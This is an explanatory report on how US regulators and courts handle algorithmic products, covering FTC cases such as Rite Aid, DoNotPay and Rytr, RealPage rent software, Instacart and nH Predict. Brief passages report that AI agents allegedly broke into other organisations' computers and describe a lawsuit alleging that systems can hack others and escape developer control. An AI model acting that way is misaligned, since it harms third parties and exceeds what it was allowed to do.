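The test comes from the FTC's *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*, which the agency issued in 1980 to calm Congress. In a later speech as head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, J. Howard Beales recalled that in the 1970s the agency had used its unfairness authority to legislate against whatever it thought contrary to public policy. Congress wrote the narrower test into the FTC Act in 1994.

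Under the 1980 statement, a small harm to a large number of people can count as a substantial injury. A federal appeals court applied this in *Orkin v. FTC* (1988). Orkin, a pest control company, had raised the annual fee on about 207,000 contracts that promised a fixed one. It collected more than $7 million, or about $34 a contract, and the court upheld the FTC's finding of substantial injury. A billing program that overcharges ten million customers by $20 each should easily meet this part of the test.

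### Rite Aid's false matches

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Two contractors helped it build a database of people it suspected of crimes in its shops. Cameras photographed customers, and software compared each face with the database and alerted staff when it found a match. In December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches across hundreds of shops.

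Even accurate software can produce many false alerts, because it compares every customer with every face in the database. Suppose the database holds 1,000 faces, and the chance of wrongly matching a customer with any given face is one in 10 million. About one customer in 10,000 will then set off a false alert. If 100,000 people visit the shops each day, staff get about ten false alerts daily, or 3,650 a year. If five people who are in the database also come in that day, and the software recognises them all, two-thirds of the day's alerts are still false. With 20,000 faces in the database, there would be about 200 false alerts a day.

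Rite Aid's database held tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC alleged that the company never tested the software's accuracy before using it, never asked its suppliers whether they had, and did not track false matches afterwards. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, said one image produced more than 900 alerts within five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Anyone monitoring the alerts would have known that most were false.

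Staff who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends or family. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) adds that Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white people were not the largest group.

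Substantial injury was the hardest part of the unfairness test to meet, because under the 1980 statement emotional harm alone does not ordinarily count. But a search or a visit from the police is more than emotional harm, and a customer who has to leave a pharmacy may go without medicine. Customers could not avoid the risk, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. Catching shoplifters is a real benefit, but the FTC objected to Rite Aid running the system without basic checks, and the only benefit of skipping those was saving money and effort.

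Rite Aid settled, so no court weighed these arguments. According to Progressive Grocer, the company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot that had run in a limited number of shops and ended more than three years earlier.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, Rite Aid would have to test it, tell customers when it had enrolled them or acted on an alert, and answer their complaints in writing. The people it had wrongly accused received no money. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years later.

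Still, customers probably could not have achieved as much themselves. Most of them did not know that the software had flagged them. Those who were flagged but never approached might also have lacked standing to sue in federal court, like most of the people with false terrorist flags in *TransUnion*. The FTC, by contrast, could treat all the false matches as the result of one careless practice.

### The "robot lawyer"

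In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, three were familiar business opportunity scams whose sellers claimed that AI would help people earn money faster. The FTC alleged that one of these sellers, Ascend, had defrauded customers of at least $25 million. Such schemes used AI mostly to attract customers, and would have done much the same harm with any other fashionable technology.

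The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about what the company's AI product could do. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", a chatbot that gave legal advice and drafted documents. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company that makes a factual claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, so making the claim without one is deceptive in itself. The FTC therefore did not need to find a customer who had lost a lawsuit because of a bad document. This policy suits AI products well because a company's failure to test its product is much easier to prove than harm to a customer. A customer with a faulty contract may not discover the fault for years, and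 may then be unable to show that a lawyer would have done better.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Techdirt compared the payment with the more than $25 million that DoNotPay had raised from investors.

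Later cases followed the same pattern:

- accessiBe agreed in January 2025 to pay $1 million. It had claimed that its AI plug-in could make any website meet the standard guidelines for access by disabled people.
- Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said in April 2025 that tests on general writing had put the figure at 53%. Workado paid nothing, but had to stop making the claim without evidence and notify its customers.
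- Air AI, which the FTC sued in August 2025, sold software that it claimed could replace human customer service staff. According to the FTC, some small businesses lost as much as $250,000. The agency was still citing the case in July 2026 as an example of its work on AI, as BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes.

### Why the FTC recovers so little

For decades the FTC won refunds for consumers by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency ask for an injunction, and courts also ordered defendants to repay the money. In the five years before 2021, the agency returned $11.2 billion to nearly 10 million people, an average of more than $1,100 each.

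The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A payday lender had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and lower courts had ordered $1.27 billion in repayments. The justices ruled unanimously that the power to grant injunctions did not include the power to order repayment.

The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act if a company has broken a specific FTC rule, such as the one on selling business opportunities. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative case against the company and then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A get-rich-quick scheme may well meet one of these conditions. An honest billing error would meet neither, so the FTC could stop the overcharge but not make the company return the money.

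*AMG* also weakens the FTC's position in settlement talks, because a company has less reason to offer refunds that a court would not order. Some payments are small for other reasons. Some companies have little money, some products cost customers very little, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

A settlement makes the next violation riskier, since a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Techdirt considers this the real threat to DoNotPay. However, the FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 data security order, which led to new security requirements but no fine.

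### Rytr

The fifth Operation AI Comply case concerned Rytr, an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. Subscribers could type a few general words and get unlimited detailed reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and that some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. It called the feature an unfair practice and accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature.

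Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the complaint described only possible injury and gave too little weight to the time honest users could save. They also saw no sign that Rytr itself had misled anyone.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled its earlier order against Rytr on 22 December 2025, its first action under the plan according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The FTC's new *Rytr Order* adopts most of the dissenters' reasoning and concludes that Rytr had not violated Section 5.

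The argument for restraint is that nearly any general tool can help someone cheat, just as a person can write fake reviews in a word processor. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in an FTC press release that condemning a service because somebody might misuse it was inconsistent with the law. The agency also has reason to be cautious because it got into trouble with Congress in the 1970s after stretching the idea of unfairness too far.

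The argument against restraint is that many businesses can each cause small losses that are hard to trace. A shopper who buys a poor kettle because of a fake review loses perhaps $15 and can't tell which reviews were fake. If 1,000 small businesses each post 50 such reviews, the FTC can bring 1,000 cases against them or one against the maker of the tool they used. Section 5 also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the agency does not have to wait for proof of actual losses.

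The dissenters were right that the evidence of injury was weak, because the complaint counted the reviews subscribers generated, not those they posted. But a tool that invents details about a product its user has barely described is much closer to a machine for fake reviews than a word processor is. An order requiring Rytr to use only details supplied by the subscriber might have solved the problem while still allowing honest use. The FTC is still pursuing fake reviews. About half an hour after announcing the reversal, it said it had sent warning letters to ten companies under its rule on consumer reviews.

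### Federal moves against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when a state requires changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the plan depends on courts accepting the federal arguments.

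The FTC (2026) published its draft answer on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. The president had dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the draft came out within days of the Supreme Court's decision on one of those dismissals.

The FTC argues that people expect an AI system to aim for accuracy. A company that steers the system's answers towards another goal without telling users may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. The main example was Colorado's AI Act, which had banned "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado had already repealed those rules, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), though the FTC also objected to the revised act.

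Suppose a hiring program gives low scores to applicants with career gaps, and so rejects many mothers. A state might require its developer to correct this. Under the FTC's theory, the correction could deceive an employer who expected the program only to predict which applicants would do the job best. But a career gap may predict little about job performance, in which case the correction makes the program more accurate.

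The claim that federal law overrides such state rules has another weakness. As Branch observes, the FTC accepts that its Act has no clause expressly displacing state law, so it has to argue that the two conflict. But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lets a company avoid deception by disclosing its model's aims. A company that corrects its program and discloses the correction could therefore obey both laws.

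Groups that disagree about much else have criticized the draft. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry about free speech under state laws but asks the agency to use its own powers with restraint too. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final version would only explain how the agency interprets the law, but it could make states hesitate to pass rules against the repeated errors that individual victims rarely detect.

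### The FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

Despite retreating elsewhere, the FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, after reports that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) describes the demands for documents that followed on 14 October. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

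The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. Such a case would fit the FTC's current policy better than an unfairness case, because it would punish a false claim rather than the technology. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### A suit over harm that has not happened yet

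Many states have their own versions of Section 5, and some let private parties sue under them. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

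California's law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, saying it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property.

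Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies. The complaint cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is more useful in law than the estimate, because a company's inability to pay for harm is one of Shavell's reasons for regulating before harm occurs.

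The plaintiffs must first show that they are allowed to sue. Since 2004, California has required private parties suing under this law to have lost money or property themselves. A risk shared by everyone on Earth is not such a loss, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But staff time counts only if it was spent on the group's ordinary mission, not on preparing the lawsuit.

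The plaintiffs also need to show that the practices break the law. The easiest case is hacking, because computer crime statutes already forbid it, although the companies can reply that they did not intend what their agents did. No statute forbids building an AI system as intelligent as a person, so for that claim the plaintiffs have to rely on the broader ideas of nuisance and unfairness, and an executive's guess about the future is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

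Even a sympathetic judge may hesitate to order the remedy. California courts can decline to use this law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how a health insurer paid for care. Deciding when five companies may train new models would be a much larger task. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to test agents only on isolated computers, would be easier to justify and supervise.

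By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. In September, Florida had similarly asked a judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was also pending, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training of its most capable models after Florida filed it.

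## RealPage: rent set by shared software

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and governments accuse it of helping landlords raise rents together. It is the best-known case in which software is alleged to have raised prices by keeping competitors from undercutting each other. Such claims fall under competition law, since consumer protection law mostly deals with what one company does to its own customers.

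RealPage has sold three of these programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), work similarly. RealPage acquired the third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), from a competitor's parent company in 2017. LRO relies mostly on information that landlords enter themselves.

### How the software recommended a rent

The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) includes the government's amended complaint, which is the fullest public account of YieldStar and AIRM. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, though many quote RealPage's own documents.

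Landlords who used either program sent RealPage nightly data on the rent actually paid on each lease after discounts, the length of the lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Public listings show asking rents but nothing about renewals. RealPage also took data from its other products, such as building-management software, and so had information on more than 16 million apartments, although landlords used YieldStar or AIRM for only about 3 million.

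The program then recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building:

1. It chose similar buildings nearby and used their leases to work out the lowest and highest rents in the local market.
2. It forecast vacancies and applications, and checked whether the building was signing leases as fast as expected.
3. If leasing was ahead or behind, or if competitors' rents had moved, it recommended a change.
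4. To decide the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, partly from competitors' leases.

Several rules pushed recommended rents up. The program never recommended a rent below the market's lowest, but it could recommend one above the highest. If it predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target instead of cutting the rent. Another rule left increases unchanged but replaced some cuts with the recent average rent.

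### Why competitors need not talk

Suppose two neighbouring buildings each have 100 tenants, who each pay $1,500 a month and cost the landlord $500. If only building A raises its rent by $50, it loses five tenants, two of whom move to building B. If both raise their rents by $50, each loses only the three tenants who would have moved elsewhere.

| | Monthly profit of A | Monthly profit of B |
|---|---|---|
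| Neither raises the rent | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 |
| Only A raises it | 95 × $1,050 = $99,750 | 102 × $1,000 = $102,000 |
| Both raise it | 97 × $1,050 = $101,850 | 97 × $1,050 = $101,850 |

Building A loses money by raising its rent alone, so a program that maximised each building's profit separately would keep both rents at $1,500. A program that maximised their combined profit would raise both rents, without the landlords having to speak to each other. But either landlord could then earn $150 more by returning to $1,500, so the higher rents last only if both keep following the program.

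RealPage made its rent recommendations easier to accept than to reject. A building manager could accept all of the day's recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. An "auto-accept" setting approved rent changes automatically, within default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, then persuade them to raise the limit later.

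Landlords still set many rents themselves. Between 2017 and mid-2023, only 40–50% of final rents for new leases were within 1% of the software's recommendation. More than 85% were within 5%, the figure the plaintiffs stress in their complaint, but 5% of a $1,500 rent is $75, more than the average overcharge economists have estimated.

Nobody outside RealPage has shown publicly whether the software optimized for landlords' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, suggest several ways this could have happened. Programmers may have written the goal into the code, the program may have learned it, or the result could have come about by mistake. If competing buildings raise their rents at the same time, few tenants leave, and the program may underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent. They also cite the economist Joseph Harrington's counterargument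 that a software company should want to recommend competitive rents, because high ones could deter landlords from adopting the program.

### $25 or $70 a month

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* that coordination through RealPage's software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent.

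The method, set out in the council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), depends on how readily tenants leave when the rent goes up. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage of tenants lost for each 1% increase. The council used 4.79 for a building that raises its rent alone and 1.93 for all apartments together, because tenants have fewer places to go if every landlord raises rents. For landlords who share a program, it took a figure in between, according to their share of the market. It then applied a standard rule for the most profitable price:

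(rent − cost) ÷ rent = 1 ÷ elasticity

Take a city where the rent is $1,750 and 25% of apartments use the same program:

- Elasticity for the group: 4.79 − 25% × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.08
- Cost implied by the current rent: $1,750 × (1 − 1 ÷ 4.08) = $1,321
- Rent if each building acted alone: $1,321 × 4.79 ÷ 3.79 = about $1,669
- Overcharge: $1,750 − $1,669 = $81

If only 10% of apartments used the program, the overcharge would be $29.

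This calculation assumes, without testing, that landlords coordinate fully. The council called its national total a probable lower bound, since landlords without the software may also raise their rents when competitors do. But the national total could be too high if landlords using the software coordinate only partly. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

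Calder-Wang and Kim did test for coordination, and their estimate is lower. They put the overcharge at about $25 a month in 2019. It would have been $53 if YieldStar and LRO, which RealPage owned by then, had coordinated with each other as well. The national totals follow by multiplication:

| Estimate | Extra rent per month | Apartments | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | 4.5 million (implied by the total) | $3.8 billion |
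| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $25 | 4.2 million | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, if the two programs coordinated | $53 | 4.2 million | $2.7 billion |

The 4.2 million is 10.4% of the 40.5 million rental homes in American metropolitan areas, based on RealPage's figures for 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim put the annual total at $1.5 billion, but their monthly total of $105 million comes to $1.26 billion over a year.

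The council took its elasticities from a 2024 draft of the same study. The 2026 version has lower elasticities, 3.26 and 1.30, but using them would raise the overcharge in the example from $81 to $137, so they don't explain why $25 is so much less than $70. Rents rose between 2019 and 2023, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from how each study treats tenants' alternatives. Calder-Wang and Kim modelled the choice between individual buildings and found that 79% of households leaving a building in their data went to a rental outside the data. Few of the tenants a landlord loses therefore go to another landlord using the same program, which limits how much landlords can gain by coordinating.

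An article on a PYMNTS site, based on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, adds that apartment buildings are usually almost full. A full building can't take in tenants who leave a neighbouring one, so landlords already compete less and have less to gain from coordinating.

### Better forecasts or coordination?

RealPage's users might charge different rents simply because the software is good at its job. A landlord who sets rents by habit may keep them too high in a recession and too low in a boom, while a program notices the change sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing, and they looked for situations in which it would have different effects from coordination:

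| Comparison | Responsive pricing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users charge less and have fewer empty apartments | Users charge more and have more empty apartments |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users charge more and have more empty apartments | The same |
| Users in areas where more landlords share the program | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

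The data covered 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 and included 7.2 million apartments in 2019. In the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer vacancies than similar buildings nearby, which is strong evidence of responsive pricing. During the recovery they had higher rents and more vacancies, but both explanations predict that.

The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests that landlords coordinated. Where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Strong local demand would have raised rents too, but it should also have filled the apartments. The number of landlords using the other program made no clear difference. But higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a full model of how tenants in ten cities choose a home.

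They used the model to work out what each building's costs must have been if its landlord maximised its own profit, and what they must have been if users of the same program maximised their combined profit. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to how many similar buildings compete for the same tenants. For 2009–2017, the data favoured the combined-profit assumption for both programs, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's (anything above 1.96 is conventionally significant). After the merger, the test statistic for full coordination between all users was 1.48, which is inconclusive.

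So both explanations appear to be partly right. The finding about the recession does not necessarily contradict the government's claim that the software resisted cutting rents, because the study ends in 2019 and most of the dated examples in the complaint are from 2020 or later. The study also cannot show that anyone agreed to anything. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), raises the further possibility that pooled data can change rents even when every landlord is still competing, because each has better information.

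### The government's case

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. In January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants, including Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage and to use its software to align their rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, of which it claimed at least 80%. Their evidence included a landlord's remark that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

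Courts condemn ordinary price fixing without asking whether it did any harm. For most other agreements they apply the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition and the defendant can point to benefits. In the tenants' own suit, a federal court in Tennessee chose the rule of reason. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the features that made the judge hesitate: landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly, kept some control over their rents and could not punish those who deviated. The technology was also new. These are largely the features that let software replace a traditional cartel, so the rule of reason makes it most expensive to bring the cases that most need economic evidence.

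RealPage reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

- When recommending a rent, the software may use a landlord's own data and public data, but generally not competitors' private data.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease.
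- Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state.
- Landlords must choose their own auto-accept limits, and limits on increases and decreases must be the same.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data, or host discussions of pricing strategy.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing under this settlement. It agreed to follow the terms while a judge in North Carolina considered whether to approve them.

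The 12-month rule is strict by past standards. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* notes that, until 2023, official guidance treated shared data more than three months old as unlikely to raise concerns. Critics object that the settlement still allows the use of public data. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing". The two-building example supports Hepner, because a program could recommend the higher rent to both landlords using only the rents on their websites. But public data leaves out renewals and discounts, so the program would have more trouble judging how far it could raise rents.

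### What tenants will get

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. They all claimed that RealPage's software had helped landlords collude. This gave them the kind of common question a class action needs, even though RealPage had three programs and the landlords did not all use the same one. On 15 October 2026 the Tennessee court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000. Other defendants have not settled, so the case continues, according to the tenants' lawyers in Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*.

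The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. The class includes anyone who paid rent between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 at a property licensed to use one of the three programs. Tenants must claim by 29 January 2027 to get any money. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas renters*, the payment per person is not yet known and will depend on the rent each claimant paid.

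The settlement fund comes to roughly $86 for each of 4.2 million apartments, before lawyers' fees, for a period of 85 months. That would cover about 4% of an overcharge of $25 a month, which adds up to $2,125 per apartment, or less than 1.5% of an overcharge of $70 a month.

People who claim will probably get more than $86, because many others won't claim. If fees and costs take a third of the fund, and tenants claim for one apartment in ten, the payout is about $570 for each of those apartments, shared among everyone who claims for having lived there. A low claim rate doesn't reduce what the landlords pay. The remaining defendants also face a larger risk, since US competition law triples damages and can make each member of a conspiracy liable for the whole loss, less what others have already paid.

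Governments have made separate deals with landlords. The District of Columbia, for example, settled with two for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

### Hotels in Las Vegas

Hotel guests brought a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, against several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, whose software recommended room rates to the operators. Part of that software came from the Rainmaker Group, the company that had sold LRO to RealPage. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025.

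The cases differed mainly in what the guests alleged. They did not claim that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or passed it between them, whereas pooled data is central to the case against RealPage. The hotels were also free to reject the recommendations. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other and argued only that the hotels' licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The court answered that a software licence does not restrain a hotel that can still charge whatever it likes, and that competitors may buy the same service from the same supplier.

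The ruling therefore doesn't clear software that works as RealPage's allegedly did, but it leaves a gap in the law. Two hotels could separately adopt a program that uses only public prices and keeps both their rates high. Guests would pay more, and there might be no agreement for a court to condemn.

### Instacart's price tests

Software can bring sellers' prices closer together when they share it, but it can also make one seller charge customers different prices for the same thing. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, published a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery app. They had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time.

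About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. A carton of eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average, which the groups said could cost a household $1,200 a year.

That figure would apply if one household always got the high prices and another always got the low ones. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said it did, a regular customer would get some of each, and the differences would largely cancel out over a year. The test showed that prices varied, but not that they depended on who the customer was. Instacart denied using personal data and compared the practice to the price tests that shops have long run in their branches. About two weeks after the report, it ended all price tests on individual items.

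No single customer could have discovered this, because each saw only one price. Competition law would not have helped either, because a shop that varies its own prices has not made an agreement with a competitor.

### State laws on algorithmic pricing

Several states have passed laws to fill these gaps. Three of them deal with software shared by competitors:

| State | In force since | Rule |
|---|---|---|
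| New York | 15 December 2025 | Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that combines data from two or more owners, even if the data is public |
| California | 1 January 2026 | In any industry, businesses may not use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or pressure others to adopt its prices |
| Connecticut | 1 January 2026 | Landlords may not set rents with software that uses competitors' private data |

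New York's law goes further than the Justice Department's settlement because it covers public data. RealPage has challenged it in court as a restriction on free speech. California's law still requires an agreement, but it makes a lawsuit easier to start because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025. Some cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence, have their own bans, according to the University of Florida.

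Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that use a customer's personal data to set individual prices by algorithm to display a notice next to the price, with a few exceptions. Penalties run up to $1,000 per violation. Customers learn from the notice that an algorithm used their data, but not whether they are paying more than other people. The requirement would not have applied to Instacart's tests if the prices really were random.

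## Automated denials: UnitedHealth's nH Predict and Australia's Robodebt

Software can also help decide whether people get care or money. In the United States, patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut short their stays in nursing facilities. They are still waiting for a trial. In Australia, a government scheme nicknamed Robodebt told hundreds of thousands of people that they had to repay benefits, often when they owed nothing. They have since received refunds and compensation. Robodebt treated averages as facts about individuals, and the patients say UnitedHealth did much the same.

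### From forecast to limit

The American patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as part of Medicare, the public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of Medicare's members now have such a plan. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed sum for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care.

After leaving hospital, an older patient may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer can refuse the stay in advance, or approve it and later decide that the patient no longer needs to be there.

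UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will stay and when they will go home.

Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip because that was the median for similar patients. About half of those patients stayed longer. Her care facility can safely use that forecast to order her a walking frame in time. But an insurer that stops paying for every such patient on day 17 will cut off about half of them too soon, even though the forecast was accurate for the group as a whole.

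The plaintiffs allege that staff targets turned the forecast into a limit. Citing the news site STAT, they say managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and disciplined or fired those who did not. On a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. Nobody could be that precise with each patient, so the target would make sense only as an average across many patients. If one patient stayed ten days longer than forecast, the employee would then need other patients' stays to total ten days less than forecast.

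UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the company's doctors, who number about 122, can refuse it. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

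However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to stay. The forecast could therefore affect the outcome even if the doctor never sees it. A patient reviewed on day 15 can lose cover ten days earlier than one reviewed on day 25. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

### The "90% error rate"

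In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure still circulating on social media in September 2026. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) explains that this figure is the share of challenged denials that were ultimately reversed. The plaintiffs allege the rate "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not yet have proof. They also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

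If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to:

- 200 appeals (0.2% of denials)
- 180 reversals (90% of appeals)
- 99,800 denials that nobody challenged

The 180 reversals are 0.18% of all denials. The appeal figures alone are consistent with any error rate from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

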